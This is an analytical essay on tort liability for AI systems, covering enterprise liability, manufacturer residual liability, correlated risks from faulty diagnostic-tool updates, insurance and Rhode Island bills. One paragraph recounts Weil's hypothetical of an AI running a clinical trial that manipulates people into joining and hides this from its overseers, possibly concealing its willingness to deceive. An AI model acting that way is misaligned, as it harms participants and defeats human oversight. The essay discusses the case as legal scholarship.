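If someone else always pays, a user has less reason to take care. Developers and hospitals, however, should have more reason to take care, which addresses a weakness of negligence law. In the earlier example, the developer and the clinician could each escape liability for omitting an £8,000 precaution, although the two precautions together would have cut expected harm from £30,000 to £5,000 a year. A single enterprise that paid for all the harm would take both precautions, because spending £16,000 would save it £25,000.

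Sharing liability weakens this incentive. If a developer and a hospital each paid half, and the hospital bore the cost of the clinician's precaution, neither would act alone. But each would spend £10,500 in total if both acted, compared with £15,000 if neither did, so they would have good reason to agree to act together. Under Chan's proposal, three parties might pay a third each. Once the developer had acted, the clinician's precaution would prevent another £20,000 of harm but save her only about £6,700, which is less than it costs her, so the hospital and developer would have to pay for part of her time. Chan expects his rule to create strong incentives for care, but it can do so only if the three parties can agree on such payments.

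The worry about users is greatest for drivers, who make many decisions the carmaker cannot see. Logue replied in 2019 that negligence law has little influence on them anyway, because few know the legal rules or the exact risks of what they do. Carmakers that had to pay the full cost of crashes would want car insurers to take on more of the risk, since insurers can now monitor speed, braking and mileage and reward good driving with lower premiums. Carmakers might also lease cars instead of selling them, so they could take a car back from a driver who had become uninsurable.

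An insurer could similarly base a hospital's premium partly on how many planted errors its radiologists catch, or on how long they have for each scan. This would give the hospital a reason to improve working conditions without making radiologists personally liable for every lapse.

The history of workers' compensation is some reason for caution about enterprise liability. The economic historian Price Fishback found that fatal accidents in American coal mines rose after states introduced workers' compensation, possibly because employers could not easily supervise miners underground. A person using an AI system at home is also hard to supervise. Under manufacturer residual liability, the manufacturer pays only when neither the operator nor the victim was negligent, which is meant to preserve the user's reason to be careful.

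Enterprise liability also affects how much people use a technology. Even a car with no defects and a careful driver will sometimes crash. Negligence law leaves the cost of those crashes out of the car's price, so Logue argues that people may buy too many cars. Ramakrishnan's worry that strict liability would drive useful models off the market applies here too, but less to a hospital tool, because its buyer pays for it and can pass on the cost. For automated vehicles, Abraham and Rabin suggest that the government could subsidise manufacturers to offset their higher liability costs.

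### When every hospital has the same tool

Insurance works well when accidents are independent. Suppose 500 hospitals use one diagnostic tool on a million scans a year, and mistakes injure about 100 patients at a cost of $100,000 each. The yearly bill will usually be between $8 million and $12 million, so an insurer can set a sensible premium.

Suppose there is also a 1 percent chance each year that an update makes the tool give wrong results with high confidence for one type of scan. Clinicians in all 500 hospitals have learned to trust the tool, so they accept its mistakes, and 10,000 more patients are injured before anyone notices. This adds only $10 million to the average yearly cost, but in the year it happens the bill is over $1 billion. Having different clinicians in each hospital gives little protection if they all respond to the tool in the same way.

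If the developer has no insurance and only $200 million in assets, it can lose no more than that, so its expected loss is about $2 million a year instead of $10 million. It would refuse to spend $5 million a year on a precaution that eliminated the risk, even though the precaution would be worth $10 million a year to patients.

Logue's third condition therefore matters beyond financial advice. He treats the risk of physical harm from AI as idiosyncratic, which fits scattered misreadings but not a faulty update that reaches every hospital at once. By his own reasoning, the case for enterprise liability is weaker for such an update, even though the injuries are physical. But unlike a market crash, a faulty update is a risk the developer can reduce, by releasing it to five hospitals before the other 495, and charging the developer for the harm gives it some reason to do so. Making hospitals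 share the cost, as Logue would, also makes more money available for compensation. If 500 hospitals split $1 billion equally, each would pay $2 million.

Whether insurers will cover such losses is uncertain. Tufts Now's *As AI use gives rise to major legal claims, businesses consider how* (2026) reports that some have excluded certain AI incidents from their policies. Sharkey and Abraham, in *Insurance and the Law of Artificial Intelligence*, predict that worries about insurability will prove exaggerated or unwarranted. Many existing policies already cover AI liability without mentioning it, and the two expect specialised cover to grow as cyber insurance did. Cyber insurance is worth $16.5 billion in the United States alone. *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, is less optimistic, noting that cyber insurance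 took about 20 years to mature and that AI is spreading much faster. Even in a thriving market, insurers might cover scattered errors but exclude those that happen simultaneously.

In *Your AI Breaks It?*, the law professor Weil addresses losses too large for any insurer to cover. He wants courts to treat frontier AI development like blasting with dynamite, an activity so dangerous that whoever carries it out pays for the resulting harm even after taking reasonable precautions. But a company cannot pay for a million deaths, and nobody will be able to sue if a catastrophe destroys the legal system. Weil would therefore have developers pay before a catastrophe happens. When an AI system causes a smaller harm that could easily have been an uninsurable catastrophe, the court would add punitive damages for the risk the developer had taken.

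In Weil's example, a drug company uses an AI system to run a clinical trial. The system cannot recruit enough people honestly, so it manipulates them into joining and does not tell its human overseers about the difficulty. Some participants suffer terrible side effects and sue. Ordinary damages would cover their injuries. Weil would set damages higher because the case reveals a system willing to deceive people, and a more capable system might have hidden that willingness until it could do far greater damage.

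The proposal works only if near misses are much more common than catastrophes. Suppose a developer and its insurers can pay at most $1 billion, and a catastrophe would cost $500 billion. If 1,000 near misses occur for every catastrophe, charging $500 million for each near miss covers the whole expected cost. If only ten occur, each charge would have to be $50 billion, far more than the developer and its insurers could pay. Weil accepts this limit and says that if near misses are rare, governments may need to approve AI systems before release, as they do with drugs.

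Weil contrasts his approach with American law on nuclear power, which helps victims recover damages but caps the industry's liability. He thinks a cap makes sense if liability is mainly meant to compensate victims, but not if it is meant to make companies reduce catastrophic risks. The cap comes with arrangements for paying victims of a large but survivable accident, whereas punitive damages for earlier near misses would go to the earlier plaintiffs unless the law put the money aside.

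American constitutional law is another obstacle. The Supreme Court said in 2003 that few punitive awards of ten or more times the victim's compensation would be lawful. A $500 million charge in a case about a $100,000 injury would be 5,000 times the compensation. In 2007 the Court added that a jury may not use punitive damages to punish a defendant directly for harming people outside the case, and Weil's charge is mostly about people outside the case. A public levy set by statute might be easier to defend.

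Courts would also need an estimate of how likely the catastrophe was, and Weil wants safety researchers to develop methods for producing one. For diagnostic tools, some of the evidence could come from counting errors. A cluster of misread scans at one hospital may indicate that the same tool is making similar mistakes at the other 499, but only if someone collects the reports. CSIS proposes a federal database of AI incidents, modelled on the one American pilots use to report their own mistakes and near misses.

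## Can a rule keep people careful and still pay for faultless accidents?

Enterprise liability pays the victims of faultless accidents but can make users less careful. In *Liability for robots II*, Guerra, Parisi and Pi (2021) propose manufacturer residual liability as a way to avoid this. Under this rule, a careless operator or victim bears the loss, and the manufacturer pays only when both took due care.

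| | Operator careful | Operator careless |
|---|---|---|
| Victim careful | Manufacturer pays | Operator pays |
| Victim careless | Victim bears the loss | Local negligence law decides |

When both the operator and the victim were careless, some legal rules make the operator pay for the whole loss, some leave the victim with nothing, and others divide the loss. The choice doesn't affect incentives in the model, because everyone in it ends up taking due care.

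Unlike product liability, the rule does not require a defect. Guerra and colleagues want it to cover "design limitations", where a machine performs badly in circumstances nobody foresaw. A surgical robot might cut out healthy tissue that it mistook for a tumour. The patient would not have to propose a better robot. The manufacturer would pay unless someone proved that the patient or the surgeon had been negligent. The patient whose rare condition the clinician and her tool misread would collect her $100,000 from the developer if the clinician was careful, and from the hospital that employs the clinician if she was not.

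The rule covers only harm to third parties. A driver hurt in her own automated car is both operator and victim, as is a chatbot user who becomes deluded. Guerra and colleagues leave such cases to product liability.

### The model in numbers

The total cost of accidents and of preventing them is

(wz/r)p(x,y)L + wx + zy + r.

Here w is how much the operator uses the machine, and z is how much the victim does the activity that exposes her to it, such as walking near traffic. Care costs the operator x and the victim y per unit of activity. L is the loss from an accident, and p(x,y) is a probability that falls as either of them takes more care. The manufacturer spends r on the machine, including safety research. Dividing by r means doubling this spending halves the expected loss. The final r is not multiplied by w because a safer algorithm, once developed, stays safer however much people use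 it.

Suppose w and z are both 1, and pL is 100 when both people take due care. The expected loss is then 100/r.

| Research spending | Expected loss | Total |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 101 |
| 5 | 20 | 25 |
| 10 | 10 | 20 |
| 20 | 5 | 25 |

Suppose a manufacturer that spends r on safety leaves an expected accident loss of 100/r. If it never pays for accidents, it spends the minimum, say 1, and leaves an expected loss of 100. If it pays the residual loss, it minimises r + 100/r, so it spends 10 and leaves an expected loss of 10. Spending another 10 would reduce that loss by only 5.

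The operator still has a reason to be careful. Suppose care costs her 3 and halves the chance of an accident. With 10 spent on research, the expected loss is 10 if she is careful and 20 if she is not. If she were careless, she would have to pay that 20 herself, so she spends the 3. If the manufacturer paid in either case, she could save 3 by being careless, and expected losses would rise by 10.

Because research is a one-off cost, widely used machines should become safer than rarely used ones. If operators used the machine 100 times as much, the best research budget would be 100, and the expected loss per use would fall from 10 to 1. A tool for an unusual disease would therefore remain riskier per scan than one for a common disease, even if its maker had ideal incentives.

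### How the liability reaches prices

Operators who take due care never pay for accidents under this rule, so they have little reason to pay extra for a safer machine, and they may not be able to recognise one. Guerra and colleagues argue that neither problem matters, because buyers who look only at the price would choose the safer machine. The price has to cover the manufacturer's research and expected liability, which together come to 101 for the most dangerous machine in the table and 20 for the one with the best research budget.

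The argument depends on how competition works. In a perfectly competitive market, prices fall to the cost of supplying one more unit, so they would not cover the cost of research that a manufacturer has already done. Guerra and colleagues leave imperfect markets to later work.

Guerra and colleagues also expect heavy users to replace old machines first. A safer machine needs less human care, which saves more effort for someone who uses it every day than for someone who uses it once a month. Manufacturers would still be liable for the remaining old machines, so they would want them out of use and might offer free upgrades, set expiry dates or lease machines instead of selling them. A bankrupt manufacturer would do none of this, so Guerra and colleagues suggest that in this case the use of an obsolete machine could be treated as negligent, or inspectors could withdraw its approval.

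The rule does not by itself stop people from using machines too much. With research at 10, one more unit of use adds 10 to expected losses. An operator who gains 6 from that unit, after paying for her own care, will go ahead because the manufacturer bears the 10. A usage fee of 10 per unit, charged by the manufacturer, would make the operator stop at the right point. The fee is easy to collect if the machine records its own mileage or operations. A hospital would pass some of the fee on to its patients, so they would face part of the cost.

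A pedestrian has no contract with anyone, so no one can charge her a fee, and she may walk near automated cars more than she would if she bore the cost of faultless accidents. Guerra and colleagues therefore call the outcome second-best. Shavell showed long ago that only the party left with the residual loss has a reason to take precautions that courts cannot check. Guerra and colleagues assign that loss to the manufacturer because they think research matters more than how much pedestrians walk. They add that manufacturers can pass costs down to operators through fees more easily than operators can pass costs up. Assigning the loss to the manufacturer seems right for diagnostic software, since few patients would get fewer scans because of liability rules.

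### Can people take the care the model expects?

The model assumes that courts know how much care is due and can see whether someone took it. Both assumptions are doubtful when a person supervises a machine. The students who overlooked a robot's errors on circuit boards had searched for about as long as people working alone, so a court would probably have found them careful.

This weakens the rule less than it seems to. Selbst worried that courts would have to choose between demanding superhuman attention from drivers and leaving victims without compensation. Under manufacturer residual liability, a court could excuse a lapse that no ordinary person can avoid, and the victim would still be paid. Because the manufacturer would pay for such lapses, it would also have a reason to design a display that prevented them. Similarly, a developer would start to care how many tumours the radiologist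 and the tool missed together, since that number would determine what it owed.

But this works only if courts count over-reliant operators as careful. If a court says the radiologist should have checked properly, the developer owes nothing. A test proposed by Yao could help. It bases a person's share of the fault on whether the conditions allowed meaningful human judgment. A clinician with 20 seconds per scan and a green banner reading "Clear" would have a good defence.

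The formula also overstates how dependable human checking is, because in it a person taking a given level of care prevents the same share of accidents whether the machine is good or bad. When radiologists trust an improved tool more and check it less effectively, the improvement can disappear. Guerra and colleagues say their results hold for more general formulas, but those still assume that more research reduces accidents. Where over-reliance cancels the gain, the manufacturer would have to spend its money on how people use the machine.

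### What is a careless operator worth to the manufacturer?

The manufacturer pays everything if the operator was careful and nothing if she was not, so it gains whenever a court finds her negligent. If courts wrongly blame careful operators for some share of the accidents in the example, the manufacturer will set its research budget based only on the accidents it still pays for.

| Share blamed on operators | Research spending | Expected loss | Manufacturer pays | Operators pay |
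|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10 | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| 36% | 8 | 12.5 | 8 | 4.5 |
| 75% | 5 | 20 | 5 | 15 |
| 99% | 1 | 100 | 1 | 99 |

A moderate rate of wrongful blame reduces safety only slightly. Wrongful blame of 36 percent raises the combined cost of research and losses from 20 to 20.5. At 75 percent the combined cost is 25, but the manufacturer's own costs, including research, fall from 20 to 10. The manufacturer would therefore pay up to 10 for a manual that courts enforced and operators could not follow, such as one requiring a driver to watch the road for hours without a lapse. The law would then reward the manufacturer for making the operator a "moral crumple zone", a person who takes the blame for a failure she had little control over.

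Guerra and colleagues see the same incentive as an advantage. Victims who can collect from the manufacturer may not bother to prove that the operator was careless, but the manufacturer will, and it can do so more easily by installing dashboard cameras or logging a surgical robot's decisions. Operators who know this will be more careful. Guerra and colleagues also require that an operator's negligence be the main cause of the harm, so a driver who glanced away during an unavoidable crash should not have to pay.

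These answers depend on accurate records. The manufacturer decides what the log contains, and it has more reason to record where the driver was looking than how late the warning came. Parisi (2023), in *Liability or No Liability?*, suggests the law might presume operators and victims negligent where the party with residual liability has no advantage in gathering evidence. This presumption would make the problem worse, because a careful clinician can rarely prove what she was paying attention to. A presumption against the manufacturer when its log is incomplete seems safer.

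Under the rule, McGee alone would owe compensation for the Key Largo crash, because he was plainly negligent and the two people he hit were not. Tesla would pay nothing, although the jury gave it a third of the responsibility and its car had recorded 22 strikeouts before that day. Guerra and colleagues would leave malfunctions to ordinary product liability, and a legislature could also keep claims for defective design. Without claims for defective design, the rule would protect manufacturers from liability in many of the accidents where investigators have found the most to criticise.

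It would also make the victims' compensation depend on how much McGee could pay. A rule with a similar name, which Hay and Spier proposed in 2005, makes the manufacturer pay when a product's user causes harm and cannot afford the damages. Combining the two rules would protect victims better but lose some of the simplicity that makes the newer rule attractive.

A careless victim also faces a sharp threshold. A pedestrian who steps out a little too quickly in front of a carefully supervised car bears her entire loss. Jurors may resist this result. Nguyen and colleagues cite research by Best and Donohue on American states that deny compensation to victims who bear 51 percent or more of the fault. Juries there were less likely to put a victim's share above half than juries in states that only reduce the award. Under manufacturer residual liability, a sympathetic jury could find that the pedestrian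 was careful and make the manufacturer pay.

### Where is the hospital?

The model includes an operator, a victim and a manufacturer, but no deployer. Here the deployer is the hospital, which chooses the tool, sets the time per scan and decides whether a second radiologist reads the scan. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) draws on Shavell's earlier work for the general lesson that if several parties can each reduce a harm, any party that bears none of the liability will do too little to prevent it. It adds that the person who approves the last step is often exposed to liability while the designer of the component that caused the error is not.

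One solution is to treat the hospital and the clinician as a single operator. *Explainability matters* (2025) groups them in much the same way, describing liability as shifting between the manufacturer on one side and the practitioner or facility on the other. A hospital that rushed its radiologists would then count as a careless operator and pay. But if its staffing was average, the developer would pay for every remaining mistake. The hospital could have prevented some of those mistakes by giving the tool the common scans and the clinician the rare ones, but it would have no liability to avoid by making that change.

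A usage fee could supply the incentive if the developer charged less per scan to hospitals that gave radiologists more time or tested them with planted errors. Guerra and colleagues discuss fees only in relation to the amount of use, but the same reasoning applies.

Parisi's version of the rule extends residual liability to any third party that controls a risk, such as the company that runs a toll road or the owner of a swimming pool. If two careful swimmers collide, the pool's owner pays, and so has a reason to improve the layout and supervision beyond what negligence law demands. A hospital resembles the pool's owner in some ways, but the developer also controls part of the risk, and Parisi assumes that only one party can carry the residual loss. Someone would have to decide whether better software or better working conditions would prevent more harm, and the answer may differ between hospitals.

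No country had adopted the rule when Guerra and colleagues wrote, and they described their conclusions as theoretical conjectures. Legislators in Rhode Island have since proposed a similar rule. According to the Rhode Island Legislature, two bills in 2025 would have made AI developers liable for harm to people who were not using the system. The developer would not have been liable if the user had been negligent, or if the system had met the standard of care for a human doing the same task. The Rhode Island Legislature's *H 8052* (2026) would make developers liable regardless of how much care they took. According to BillTrack50, a legislation tracker, it would apply only if the AI did something that would be negligent or deliberately wrongful in a human, and neither the user nor an intermediary who modified the system was at fault.

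Those conditions fit an agent that acts alone better than a clinician and a tool looking at the same scan. If a competent human would have seen the tumour, the tool fell below the human standard, but the clinician who accepted its answer may also have been at fault. If no competent human would have seen it, neither the clinician nor the tool fell below that standard. The patient recovers from the developer only when the tumour was visible and the clinician had a good reason to defer to the tool. Guerra and colleagues' rule avoids this difficulty because it doesn't depend on whether the machine behaved like a careful person.

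Business groups objected to the 2026 bill on grounds that also apply to manufacturer residual liability. The Rhode Island Business Coalition (2026) said that a model's original developer has little ability to see or control how others use it. Gilrein (2026), testifying for the technology group TechNet, warned that companies releasing open models could be strictly liable for injuries from other people's products, and preferred a negligence standard. The objection is weak for a firm that sells one diagnostic tool to known hospitals and can charge them by the scan, but much stronger for an open model that anybody can download, because its developer cannot collect a usage fee or update old copies.

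### Paying the state instead of the victim

Guerra and colleagues exclude machines that need no operator. They explain that, for those machines, their rule becomes strict liability for the manufacturer, with a defence if the victim was careless. Shavell (2019), in *On the Redesign of Accident Liability for the World of Autonomous Vehicles*, considers such machines and argues that ordinary strict liability would hardly improve safety.

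Suppose two self-driving cars collide and each owner loses $25,000. If each compensates the other, each still ends up $25,000 poorer, as if there were no liability. Because each bears only half of the accident's $50,000 cost, both owners will travel too much and demand too little safety. For example, if another 1,000 miles of travel would cause an average of 0.015 accidents, the expected harm is $750. The owner faces only $375 of it, so she will make the trip if it is worth $500 to her. Making the manufacturers pay doesn't change this, since they recover the same $375 through a mileage fee.

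Shavell proposes paying the damages to the state. Each owner would bear her own $25,000 loss and pay another $25,000, directly or through the manufacturer's mileage fee, so she would face the full $50,000. People who wanted compensation would buy insurance for their own injuries, which Shavell considers cheaper than lawsuits. In principle the rule also works for cars with drivers, because a driver who faces the whole loss has every reason to be careful.

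This is a problem for manufacturer residual liability when two automated cars collide, because both owners would receive compensation and each manufacturer would pay for only half the harm. It matters much less in a hospital, because the patient does not injure the radiologist and so the developer's payment already equals the whole loss. Shavell himself thinks strict liability with a defence against careless victims may work tolerably well where one side causes the harm and the other suffers it.

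Guerra and colleagues object that victims should receive the money, both as a matter of justice and because people who gain nothing from suing will not sue. Shavell recognises that the two owners could save $50,000 between them by hiding their collision, but he expects the cars' electronic records to prevent this. Nobody automatically records a missed tumour as an accident, so paying the state would be a poor way to reveal medical errors.

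Wagner's *Double Liability for Autonomous Vehicles?* calls the idea too "outlandish" to appeal to lawmakers and traces it to a 1990 article by Finsinger and Pauly. Wagner still takes the theory seriously because, if Shavell is right, the basic practice of making one person compensate another has been a mistake for two thousand years.

### Could negligence law manage without a new rule?

In *Automatorts*, a preliminary draft, Talley (2019) argues that familiar negligence-based rules can produce the right precautions if courts ask whether an algorithm's designer prepared it for enough kinds of situation, rather than whether the algorithm was careful at the moment of a crash. In Talley's model, the car avoids every accident in situations it was designed for and behaves erratically in all others, where only the pedestrian's care can help.

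He finds that ordinary damages may be too low to make the designer meet the standard. Suppose that in each situation the designer left out, a pedestrian spends 2 on care and still has a 10 percent chance of losing 100. Each situation costs society 12, but the designer expects to pay only 10 in damages, so it may prefer to fall short of the standard and pay. Raising the award to 120 raises the expected payment to 12. If the designer then meets the standard, nobody collects the larger award.

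Under this version, careful pedestrians bear the remaining losses themselves once the designer has met the standard, so the rule prevents accidents but does not pay for the faultless ones. Talley shows that strict liability with a defence against careless victims can also work, again with larger awards. That rule does pay for faultless accidents, and it closely resembles what Guerra and colleagues propose. However, Talley warns that it would discourage people from adopting automated cars if human drivers remained liable only for negligence.

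Guerra and colleagues reply that their rule is simpler because a court never has to decide how much research was enough. With the numbers used above, the right amount of research is 10. If a court mistakenly set the standard at 4, the manufacturer would do only 4, and the expected loss would be 25. Shavell makes the same point about cars, where he doubts that judges could say whether sensors should detect black ice. But manufacturer residual liability still requires a court to decide how much care an operator owed. That may be easier when a surgeon used a robot on the wrong patient than when someone spent an afternoon watching a screen on which nothing went wrong.

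Talley's draft opens with the crash in Tempe, but his model includes only human drivers and cars that drive themselves. He lists cars with human monitors, like Uber's test car, among the extensions he had not yet worked out.
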